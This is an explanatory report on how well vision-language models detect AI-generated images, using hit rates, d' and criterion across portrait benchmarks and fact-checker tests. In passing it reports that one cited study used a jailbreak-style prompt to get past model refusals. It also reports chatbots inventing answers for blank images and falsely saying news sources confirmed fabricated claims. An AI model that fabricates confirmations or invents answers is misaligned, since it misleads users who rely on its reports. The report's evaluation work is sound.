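# Do vision-language models trust images too much, and does prompting them to doubt help against AI-generated images?

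## What it means for a model to trust an image

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts both images and text. People use it to describe photographs, read receipts and screenshots, and answer questions about what a picture shows. Some of those pictures come from a generator, an AI system that makes images, and people now struggle to identify them by eye. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 lay participants detected 48.5% of the images from one recent generator and 51.0% of those from another, about the rate expected from guessing. Three of the four vision-language models in the same study detected 5% or fewer. Such results have led researchers to suspect that the models trust images too much, and to try instructing them to doubt. Whether that works depends on what trust means and how one measures it.

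### From pixels to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, so a picture must first become a sequence of tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, a small network, translates each list into the number format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the translated patches along with the question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings", and predicts an answer one token at a time. Inside a typical encoder, the patches also influence one another, so the numbers for each patch reflect the whole scene as well as the local detail, as the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

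OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels in its recent models, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for the Claude models. Both companies may shrink a large image before the model processes it, which removes some fine detail.

Nothing along this route checks where the image came from. A file may carry a record of the camera, date or editing software, but neither company's models receive that metadata. Training does not add this check either. Lee and colleagues first train their projector on images with questions and answers, minimising the error on the answer tokens. They then train it on mathematics problems shown as images, with rewards for reasoning in the required format and for reaching the right answer. Neither stage rewards the model for working out where an image came from. A photograph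 of a dog and a generated picture of a dog call for the same answer to "what animal is this?", so a model that says "dog" both times does everything such training rewards. Traces of the generator may well survive in the patches, and a model may have learned to use them. But when someone asks whether a picture is real, the model answers by the same process it would use to name the dog's breed. Anthropic tells developers that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated".

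### Three things called trust

The clearest case is the authenticity judgement, where someone asks the model whether an image is real or generated. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), for instance, gives each model an image and a fixed instruction to judge whether AI made it, without metadata or hints about the content. Over-trust here means accepting generated images as real too often.

A model can also use an image as evidence when nobody has asked whether it is authentic. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave four older models 500 fact-checked political news items, half of them true and half false, and had them rate how likely a social media user would be to share each one. Attaching the item's picture raised resharing by 14.5% for false news and by 5.3% for true news. Image generators can add to this problem by giving a false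 claim the visual conventions of a trusted source, which *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) calls "evidentiary credibility transfer". But an image's authenticity doesn't determine whether the claim it accompanies is true. A generated diagram can illustrate a true claim, and a model that judged authenticity perfectly could still pass on a false story if it came with a genuine photograph.

Research on conflicting evidence uses "trust" in another sense, for the weight a model gives an image relative to its prior knowledge or an accompanying text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) works with 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. A model asked to name the colour can follow the image or what it has learned about strawberries. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) found that the choice in eleven open models depends separately on how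 clear the image is and how strong the expectation is. For conflicts between an image and an accompanying text, *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) distinguishes giving the text too much weight ("Knowledge Inertia") from giving the image too much ("Sensory Capture"). A model's choice does not by itself reveal the weights. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) shows how a model can weight visual evidence more heavily and still follow the text, because the text may contain stronger evidence.

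A model can show one of these kinds of trust without another. If it answers "red" when asked the colour of the blue strawberry, it has disregarded the image, but it might still call the picture a genuine photograph. Concern about generated images is mainly about this judgement of authenticity, which is also practical to test because every image has a right answer.

### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

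In this report, the thing to detect is always a generated image. The hit rate, H, is the share of generated images that the model calls generated. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of real images that it calls generated. Papers often report H as recall on generated images and 1 − F as recall on real images.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It depends on the base rate b, the share of generated images in the test set:

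accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

Balanced accuracy removes that dependence by taking the plain mean of the accuracy on each kind of image, (H + 1 − F) / 2. Macro F1, another common score, is the mean of the F1 for "generated" and the F1 for "real". The F1 for a label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of images given that label for which it is correct. Macro F1 gives both labels equal weight, but it still changes with the base rate because precision does.

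A model that labels every image as AI-generated has a perfect hit rate but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a model that guesses at random. Less extreme biases are harder to spot. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when language models decide to use a tool, describes two models with opposite faults and balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely calls the tool, even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

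### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two faults. Suppose that each image produces some amount of evidence that a generator made it. Generated images produce more on average and real ones less, and the two bell curves overlap. The model answers "generated" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

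d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means that the model cannot distinguish generated images from real ones. A positive c means that it is biased towards answering "real", and a negative c that it is biased towards "generated". Over-trust is a low hit rate together with a positive c. A low hit rate alone is not enough to establish over-trust, because a model that labels half of the generated images and half of the real ones "generated" is guessing without a bias towards either answer.

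The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, given in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), replaces the hit rate with (hits + 0.5) / (N + 1), where N is the number of generated images, and adjusts the false-alarm rate on real images the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed it in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* for Claude Fable 5, which caught all 132 generated portraits but also flagged 15 of the 66 real ones. With the correction, d' is 3.41 and c is −0.97; without it, an arbitrary cap on z produced 5.50 and −2.00. (Anthropic's statement that Claude cannot detect generated images is evidently better read as a warning against relying on it than as a measurement.) The correction also makes d' depend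 on the size of the test near the ceiling. A perfect score gives about 4.0 on 20 images of each kind and about 6.6 on 1,000 of each.

### Two invented models

Take two imaginary models. Model R leans towards "real": it catches 60% of generated images and raises a false alarm on 5% of real ones. Model G leans towards "generated", with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 40%. For Model R, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d' = 1.90 and c = +0.70. For Model G, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d' = 1.90 again and c = −0.70. The two separate real from generated images equally well, and their balanced accuracy is the same, 77.5%. Their plain accuracy depends on the test set:

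| Share of generated images | Accuracy, Model R | Accuracy, Model G | Macro F1, Model R | Macro F1, Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 63.5% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 63.5% | 91.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Model R looks like a much better detector than Model G when one image in ten is generated, but the ranking reverses when nine in ten are, even though the models are the same in every row.

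Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix of real and generated images, but it does depend on the criterion, c. At a d' of 1.90 it peaks at 83% when c is zero, with a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 17%. Suppose a prompt tells Model R to be suspicious and only lowers its threshold. As c falls from +0.70 to zero, balanced accuracy rises from 77.5% to 83%. If the prompt pushes c down to −0.70, Model R performs the same as Model G: its hit rate has risen from 60% to 95%, but its balanced accuracy is back to 77.5%. Reporting only the hit rate would make this look like a large improvement. A remedy that left c at +0.70 and raised d' to 2.5 would increase the hit rate only to 71%, but it would also reduce false alarms from 5% to under 3%.

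To evaluate a remedy, we therefore need to know whether it raises d' or only moves c. Moving c can be worth doing, since the best threshold depends on how common generated images are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, but it does not make the model any better at telling generated images from real ones.

Experiments support the distinction between sensitivity and criterion. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of language models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations and then training each model to imitate its own altered copy. Sensitivity did not change significantly, while accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found roughly the reverse in human analysts, whose d' for real against generated images rose by 0.36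 after training, while c moved by a non-significant −0.12. The training included real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, so that the analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as proof that an image was generated. *Cognitive Inception* (2025) reports that models given a skeptical prompt were strongly biased towards calling every input generated, which means that c shifted, whether or not d' did.

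The value of c depends on the images as well as the model. Suppose Model R is tested on images from a newer generator and catches only 30% of them, with false alarms still at 5%. Its d' drops to 1.12 and its c rises to +1.08, although its threshold has not moved. The generated images are now closer to the real ones, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. A comparison before and after a remedy therefore needs the same images both times.

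The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, moving the threshold alone will change the computed d' somewhat. A graded score for each item avoids this problem by allowing d' to be estimated across all thresholds at once, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does for language models that judge whether a text is AI-written. But *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vision-language model usually returns only a decision. Such decisions provide data at only one threshold. A small gain in d' that comes with a large shift in c is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at telling real images from generated ones.

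## How often models call generated images real

Kim and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models from nine companies on 198 face portraits, a third of them real photographs, and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits from the same collection. The hit rates and false alarm rates show no bias common to all the models. Some accepted nearly every portrait as real, and one rejected most of the real photographs.

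### The portrait benchmark

The real portraits come from FFHQ, a public collection of photographs. In July 2025 the researchers had two generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each describe every photograph and then make a new portrait from the description. The models judged three versions of each of 66 faces, one real and two generated, one picture at a time. A small white patch covers the bottom right corner of every picture to hide any mark there that could reveal whether the picture was generated.

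Each model first received four correctly labeled portraits, two real and two generated, so the test was not zero-shot. Human participants likewise had four practice trials with feedback. The instructions described the model as a "careful image forensics evaluator" in a benchmark for detecting AI images, and asked for a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. A chatbot has neither the labeled examples nor the instruction to look for generated images when someone uploads a picture and asks about something else.

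In June 2026, the best of 14 models did about as well as young adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B both reached a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.7%. People in their twenties averaged 88.5%, people in their sixties 65.9%, and all adults 85.2%. Four weeks later, Kim and colleagues tested five more models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in the main run, its lowest score. Over five further runs with different labelled examples, it averaged 91.9% and Sol averaged 92.1%.

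The gain was in sensitivity (d'), which was 2.33 for people in their twenties and 2.42 for the June leaders, but 3.13 for Sol and 3.41 for Fable 5. The confidence intervals for Sol and Fable 5 overlap, so it is unclear which separates the images better, but both intervals are entirely above the young adults' score. Sensitivity rose this much in four weeks, so these scores may not describe models released since.

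How far this result applies to generated images in general depends on how hard the portraits are to judge, and the human scores suggest that they are fairly easy. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from generators released since 2025 only 54% of the time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, found a success rate of 62% over about 287,000 judgements by players of an online quiz. The adults in the portrait study did much better than either group, even though most of them took the test on a phone. They had volunteered through online communities and social media, which may have favoured people who were good at the task. But the narrowness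 of the task probably matters more, because every picture showed a single face and came from one photograph collection or one of two generators.

The models may do far worse on harder images, as most models in *Can You Trust What You See?* did. The high scores may also partly reflect training data. FFHQ is public, and the human study's website has served the generated portraits since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on these pictures.

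### Too trusting and too suspicious

Applying the formulas for d' and c to the counts of Kim and colleagues, with the correction for extreme rates, gives these figures for six of the models in the main run:

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% |
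| GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 4.5% | 2.42 | +0.42 | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2% | 16.7% | 2.22 | −0.16 | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 58.3% |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick clearly over-trusts images. It caught 24 of the 132 generated portraits and flagged one of the 66 real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 127 generated portraits but also flagged 45 real ones. The two models have similar sensitivities, 1.11 and 1.27, so they are about equally able to tell generated portraits from real ones. Nearly all of the difference in their behaviour comes from the criterion, which is how readily each model calls a portrait generated.

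Bias considerably lowers the accuracy of some of these models. If the two bell curves are equally wide, a model with Llama's sensitivity and no bias would have a balanced accuracy of about 71%, 13 points more than Llama achieved. By the same calculation, bias lowers Opus 4.8's accuracy by about 10 points, Fable 5's by about 7, and Sol's by little more than one. It had almost no effect on the human participants' accuracy, since their average criterion stayed near zero in every age group. Older people more often mistook generated images for real ones and real images for generated ones because their d' was lower (0.87 for those in their sixties).

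These figures limit how much telling models to doubt can help. An instruction that only lowered the threshold for calling an image generated could improve Llama's score considerably. It would also make Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 flag more real photographs, when they already flag too many, and Fable 5 already catches every generated image in this test.

Some current models still over-trust images. GLM-4.6V, Mistral Medium 3.1 and GPT-5.4 were more accurate on real photographs than on generated portraits by 64, 47 and 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were within two points of equal accuracy on both. Price and rank within a company's range are a poor guide to performance. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship in the June group, scored almost 23 points below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The three Claude models all lean towards "generated", but OpenAI's models range from GPT-5.4's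 strong lean towards "real" to near neutrality. A model's tendency to answer "real" also varies with the generator, since 15 of the 19 models, like the human participants, caught fewer of the ChatGPT-4o portraits than of those from Imagen 3.

### Unstable answers and misplaced confidence

Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark six times per model, each time with a different set of four labelled examples. On average, 25.7% of a model's answers changed at least once over the six runs. Fewer answers change in a single repeat, because there are fewer chances for a change. Between the main run and any one other run, Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8% of its answers and GPT-5.4 changed 14.4%.

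Part of this variation is noise. The researchers repeated the main run for four models 15 days later, using exactly the same prompt and the setting that makes output most repeatable. Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and Qwen3-VL-235B changed 2.0%, far fewer than when the examples changed too, so the choice of examples does affect their answers. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% and GPT-5.4 changed 11.6%. That is most of the change the researchers had seen with new examples, which therefore add little to the variation these two models show anyway.

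Overall scores can also vary widely with the choice of examples. GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.0% to 82.2% across the sets of examples, and even Sol fell to 84.5% with one of them. The examples alone may account for slightly less than the full variation, because the labelled examples came from the same pool as the test images, so the test images also differed slightly between runs. Google's Gemma 4 31B kept nearly the same score even though 29% of its individual answers changed at some point, because the changes cancelled out.

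Comparing one run with a remedy to one run without it can therefore show a difference that the remedy didn't cause. In a small trial in the same study, Sol's balanced accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.3% when its reasoning effort was set to the maximum. Thirteen of its 198 answers changed, for a net gain of three portraits. Sol corrected seven mistakes on generated portraits but made five new ones, and its only false alarm disappeared. The study didn't repeat Sol's ordinary run, so there is no way to tell whether the improvement is noise.

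Some changes to the prompt have little effect. In another trial, four models were told to answer as a typical participant in their twenties or sixties instead of as a forensic evaluator. The share of "generated" answers changed by at most 3.3 points, and balanced accuracy by at most 3.8. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when answering as someone in their sixties than as someone in their twenties. The trial covered only 60 pictures, and neither role included an instruction to be suspicious, so the results don't show how a skeptical prompt would affect the answers.

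Unstable verdicts would be less of a problem if models were less confident when they were likely to be wrong, since people could then ignore the doubtful ones. In June, most models reported almost the same confidence for wrong answers as for right ones, usually within two points. Llama 4 Maverick had an average confidence of 87.5 but got 58.3% right, and one of the three best June models accepted a generated portrait as natural with a confidence of 95. The July models' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. That gap was 9.3 points for Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. But a model can still be biased when its average confidence is close to its accuracy, as Fable 5 was, if anything, slightly underconfident overall and still flagged nearly a quarter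 of the real photographs as generated.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

The models' one-sentence reasons sound like an expert's. About half mention surfaces that are too smooth, and nearly as many mention skin texture, lighting, or an uncanny or too-perfect appearance. None of the 3,738 reasons that Kim and colleagues collected mentions intuition or uncertainty, whereas about half of the human participants reported going by a feeling. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini sort the reasons into 15 categories without access to the right answers. GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the models tested, but a simple keyword count gave similar results.

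Answers that cited over-smoothness were right 13.2 percentage points more often than average overall. Compared with the average for each type of image, they were right 24.4 points more often on generated portraits but 77.6 points less often on real photographs. Answers that said the picture looked natural or realistic showed the opposite pattern. They were right 73.0 points less often than average on generated portraits and 17.1 points more often on real ones.

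This reversal would appear if models simply mentioned smoothness whenever they answered "generated", since that answer is right on a generated portrait and wrong on a real photograph. It does not prove that smoothness is worthless as evidence, because even a careful observer mostly cites smoothness when about to answer "generated". Comparing answers with the same verdict is more informative. Among "generated" verdicts, those that cited over-smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than those that did not. Among "real" verdicts, those that mentioned skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. Those that called the picture natural were right only 3.5 points more often, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

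Remarks about particular surfaces carry some information, but the study detected none in general impressions. Even when a remark is useful, the output doesn't show whether the model relied on the smoothness it mentioned or reached its verdict first and explained it afterwards. In one published example, a model correctly called a portrait AI-generated but wrongly attributed it to StyleGAN2, a generator the study did not use. Mistaken verdicts are hard to spot when checking a picture because they come with the same kind of explanation as correct ones.

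### Chatbots and fakes in circulation

Chatbots sometimes call generated images real, even when the same company's generator made them. The Star's *AI's blind spot* (2025) describes two cases investigated by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. In 2025, people looking for Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing charges in a corruption case, asked Google's AI mode about a picture that appeared to show him in Portugal. It said the picture was authentic, but AFP traced the image to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's Nano Banana. In the other case, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both called a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir genuine, although Gemini had generated it. These cases do not show how often chatbots make this error, because correct answers are unlikely to be reported.

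*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts made 20 videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora, each illustrating a false claim, and removed the visible Sora watermark with a free tool. They asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 answers (95%), ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Gemini in 31 (78%). Some answers also supported the false claim. For example, ChatGPT and Gemini told the testers that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, an invented arrest of a six-year-old immigrant.

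With the watermark left on, Gemini made no mistakes, while ChatGPT was wrong in 7.5% of its answers and Grok in 30%. Grok misidentified the watermark on one video as the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. The improvement over videos without the watermark suggests that the chatbots relied mostly on the watermark and found little other evidence in the footage.

NewsGuard reasonably counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it leaves the user uninformed. Grok's 95% failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often it accepted a video as real. The second prompt was meant to test whether a more explicit question helps, but Chomnalez and Marchl give only combined figures for both prompts.

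A larger gap is that all 20 videos were generated, so the test gives a hit rate (7.5% for ChatGPT) but no false alarm rate. ChatGPT's criterion c is still probably positive, because with a hit rate that low, ChatGPT would have to flag at least 92.5% of real videos for c to be zero or negative, which is hard to believe. Its sensitivity can't be determined from this test. If ChatGPT also flagged 7.5% of real videos, its d' would be zero and its few correct answers would be luck. If it flagged 1%, its d' would be about 0.9, not far below Llama's on the portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 would look excellent on such a test if it behaved as it did with the portraits.

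Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. An analysis from August 2026 lists 39 major errors in the first five months. Thirty-three of them occurred before the articles appeared, and in at least ten of these, one or more models accepted an AI-generated picture or video as real. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane.

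Many of the other errors were about where or when genuine footage was filmed. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook footage of a 2025 march for one in 2026. Correctly judging the footage to be real would not have prevented these errors. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and it repeated this after Full Fact had published its article. Finding only one such false alarm is weak evidence that they are rare, because a fact-checker mostly investigates material that turns out to be false or miscaptioned, which gives an over-suspicious model few chances to be wrong. The analysis also lists errors without the total number of questions, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

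OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that the reporters had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the image files. The second point matters here because a model given a link may answer from the text of the post or a web search without processing the picture. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, probably when most of the charity's articles were already online. Full Fact had itself seen models correct their answers by citing its articles, including all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture. Such corrections are weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer on the first day, when a false picture is spreading and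 nobody has yet written about it.

A test can also use only real images. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures taken by photojournalists at news events. According to The Star, all seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from. That task is harder than judging authenticity, so a chatbot could fail it completely and still correctly accept all ten photographs as real. If the researchers had asked whether the pictures were real, the test would have measured only false alarms, and Llama 4 Maverick would have scored close to full marks because it accepts nearly everything as real.

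## Why a model accepts a generated image

In a test by Kim and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick accepted more than four in five of the generated portraits as real. Its image encoder may have picked up too little difference between generated portraits and photographs, or it may have passed the difference on to a language model that tends to answer "real" anyway. Outside a test, a model may accept a generated image simply because nobody asked whether it was real. The model's stated reasons can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they tend to follow its verdict.

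### What the image encoder picks up

The language model gets only the numbers the vision encoder passes on, so it cannot use a difference the encoder has lost. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how well three encoders preserve the difference between real and generated images. The oldest, CLIP, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The newer two, Perception Encoder and MoE-ViE, also place pictures and text in a shared space.

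This allowed the researchers to sort pictures using nothing but words. They took the embedding of "an AI-generated image" and subtracted the embedding of "a real image". The result is an arrow that points from "real" towards "generated", which they call the generation direction, w. Each picture x then receives a score, s(x):

w = f("an AI-generated image") − f("a real image")

s(x) = ⟨z(x), w⟩

Here f is the text encoder and z(x) is the picture's embedding. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which grows the further the embedding lies along the arrow.

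Xu and colleagues scored the images in 24 test sets, which covered more than 90 generators. With CLIP, the average generated image scored 0.3 standard deviations above the average real one. The gap was 2.1 standard deviations with Perception Encoder and 2.4 with MoE-ViE. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, and guessing gives 50%. It was 55.7% for CLIP, 95.7% for Perception Encoder and 93.5% for MoE-ViE. None of the 11 trained forensic detectors in the comparison had an AUC above 94.0%.

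The gap is much like d', since both measure the distance between two averages in standard deviations. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and 5% of real photographs score above a model's threshold. At that threshold, a model with a gap of 0.3 would catch 9% of generated images and have a c of +1.50, while one with a gap of 2.1 would catch 68% and have a c of +0.60. A poor encoder can therefore produce the low hit rate and positive criterion that define over-trust, even in a model that flags real photographs as often as other models do.

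The reason the newer encoders do so much better is less certain. Xu and colleagues suggest that their training data may have included more generated images. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) add, in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, that some captions identify the picture as AI-generated, so an encoder that learns from captions is directly taught to tell generated images from real ones. But captions can't be the full explanation, because simple classifiers also detect generated images well from the features of DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images alone.

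The arrow measures more than authenticity. Real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs, so it partly measures whether a picture is a photograph. A generated image that looks like an ordinary phone snapshot would presumably lack that part of the signal. Resizing a photograph and saving it in another format typically shifted its score by about 0.9 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues reduced these distortions by comparing descriptions of the same type of picture, such as a painting by AI and a painting by a human artist, and by correcting for file format. This raised the AUC with MoE-ViE to 98.2%.

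The two-sentence test also understates what CLIP retains. *DF-LLaVA* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers using CLIP's features were over 90% accurate on images from various generators. A similar classifier reached only about 70% on the final layer of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The drop suggests that some of the signal is lost or becomes harder to extract in the language model, although the two figures come from different experiments. The 90% figure is also for older generators. When Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of CLIP-based detector on eight test sets from recent generators, its AUC was 43.5%, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on newer images might recover some of the lost accuracy.

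The encoder is a convincing explanation for older open models that use CLIP, such as LLaVA-1.5. It is harder to apply to commercial chatbots because their encoders are not public, and Xu and colleagues never asked a vision-language model to judge the images. At least on the portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol's d' of 3.13 shows that its answers reflected plenty of evidence about which images were generated.

### A default of belief

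Some researchers have looked to human psychology for the cause. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed that people believe what others tell them, usually without even thinking to doubt it, unless something triggers suspicion. According to the theory, this tendency is useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. Levine's IAI essay *When to believe lies* summarises hundreds of experiments in which people sorted true statements from false ones. They were right 54% of the time on average, and they believed more often than they doubted even after a warning that some of the statements might be lies.

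*Cognitive Inception* proposes that models, like people, accept visual input by default until something triggers doubt, and that a skeptical prompt can be that trigger. The paper attributes the human default to effort, since trusting is easier and people are "too lazy to doubt".

That is an odd reading to borrow, because Levine abandoned it. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, an overview on a personal website, Levine recalls first attributing the bias to lazy thinking and later concluding that it is "functional, adaptive, and conducive to correct inference". The analogy also fits models worst on effort, because writing "real" takes a model about as much computation as writing "generated". Reasoning at length before answering takes more computation, and training may reward short answers, but a model can cut its reasoning short before either verdict.

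Levine's later account transfers better to models because it depends on how common deception is. If nearly all the pictures in a model's training data were real, or if the accompanying text treated them as real, the model would have made few errors by leaning towards "real". This is a conjecture, and I know of no experiment in these studies that tests it.

The behaviour does not match well either. In Levine's first deception experiment, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, participants in the high-suspicion condition still leaned towards belief, and Levine reports that he has never found the opposite lean since. Models are much easier to push towards doubt. In *Cognitive Inception*, a skeptical prompt was enough to make them call nearly every image generated. Even without such a prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68% of the real portraits as generated. People showed almost no lean in either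 direction on those portraits. That may be because judging a picture in a test differs from listening to someone speak, which is what the theory was about.

Even if models' behaviour did match people's, that would not show a shared cause. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival theory in which people weigh whatever information they have by Bayesian reasoning. The two theories propose very different mechanisms but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. If similar behaviour can't settle which mechanism humans use, it is poor evidence that humans and neural networks share one.

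Some of what looks like trust in pictures could also be a general habit of the language model. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) gave four language models written statements, with no pictures, and a simple prompt asking whether each was deceptive. The models leaned towards "truthful". The study points to training that rewards helpfulness, and to models judging whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its author is lying. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a different explanation, that models inherit the bias from the human language they learn from and then amplify it. Neither explanation involves images, but judging a statement's honesty is different enough from judging a picture's origin that the habit may not carry over.

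### Tasks that never raise the question

One part of truth-default theory describes chatbots well. The question of authenticity does not come up without a trigger. If someone uploads a picture and asks which street it shows, the model names a street. Training explains this without any need for psychology, because it rewards answering the question the user asked.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) measures how often models answer a question about a picture when the image gives no basis for an answer. The study put 1,000 questions about pictures to nine open models and replaced each picture with a plain black rectangle. It counted a model as having registered the blank if statements such as "The image is completely black" became much more probable than with the original picture and the model's output probabilities changed substantially. In 47.8% of cases, the model registered the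 blank and either declined to answer or pointed out the blank. In another 28.1%, it registered the blank but made up an answer anyway.

So a model can have information that something is wrong with a picture and still answer as if the picture were fine. A black rectangle is a far more obvious problem than a good generated image, though. Whether a model answers anyway also seems to depend on its training. The two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. Within two older model families, the larger model made up answers more often than the smaller one.

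Training can teach models to use generated images as ordinary evidence. *VisionFoundry* (2026) trains models on generated pictures with questions and answers about what they show. In a controlled comparison, this improved scores on several tests of visual perception slightly more than training on natural pictures did, for example by 2.6 points on one test of three-dimensional understanding. This training rewards a model for taking the generated scene at face value.

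The four models in the resharing experiment by Plebe and colleagues were also never asked whether a picture was genuine, only whether they would reshare the news item it came with. Pictures increased resharing more for false news than for true news, so they made the models worse at choosing what to share as well as more willing to share. However, a picture need not be fake to have this effect. The set-up was also unusual, because the researchers used a prompt modelled on jailbreaks to get past the models' refusals and assigned the models personas. Personas with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) reshared more false news. Claude 3 Haiku was the most robust of the four models.

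In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated images themselves cause errors when a model describes them. They began by making generated copies of natural pictures. GPT-4V described each picture, and GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated many candidates, from which automatic filters chose a close match. When asked the same yes-or-no questions about objects in both versions, LLaVA-1.5 answered 90.0% of one set correctly for the natural pictures and 84.4% for the copies.

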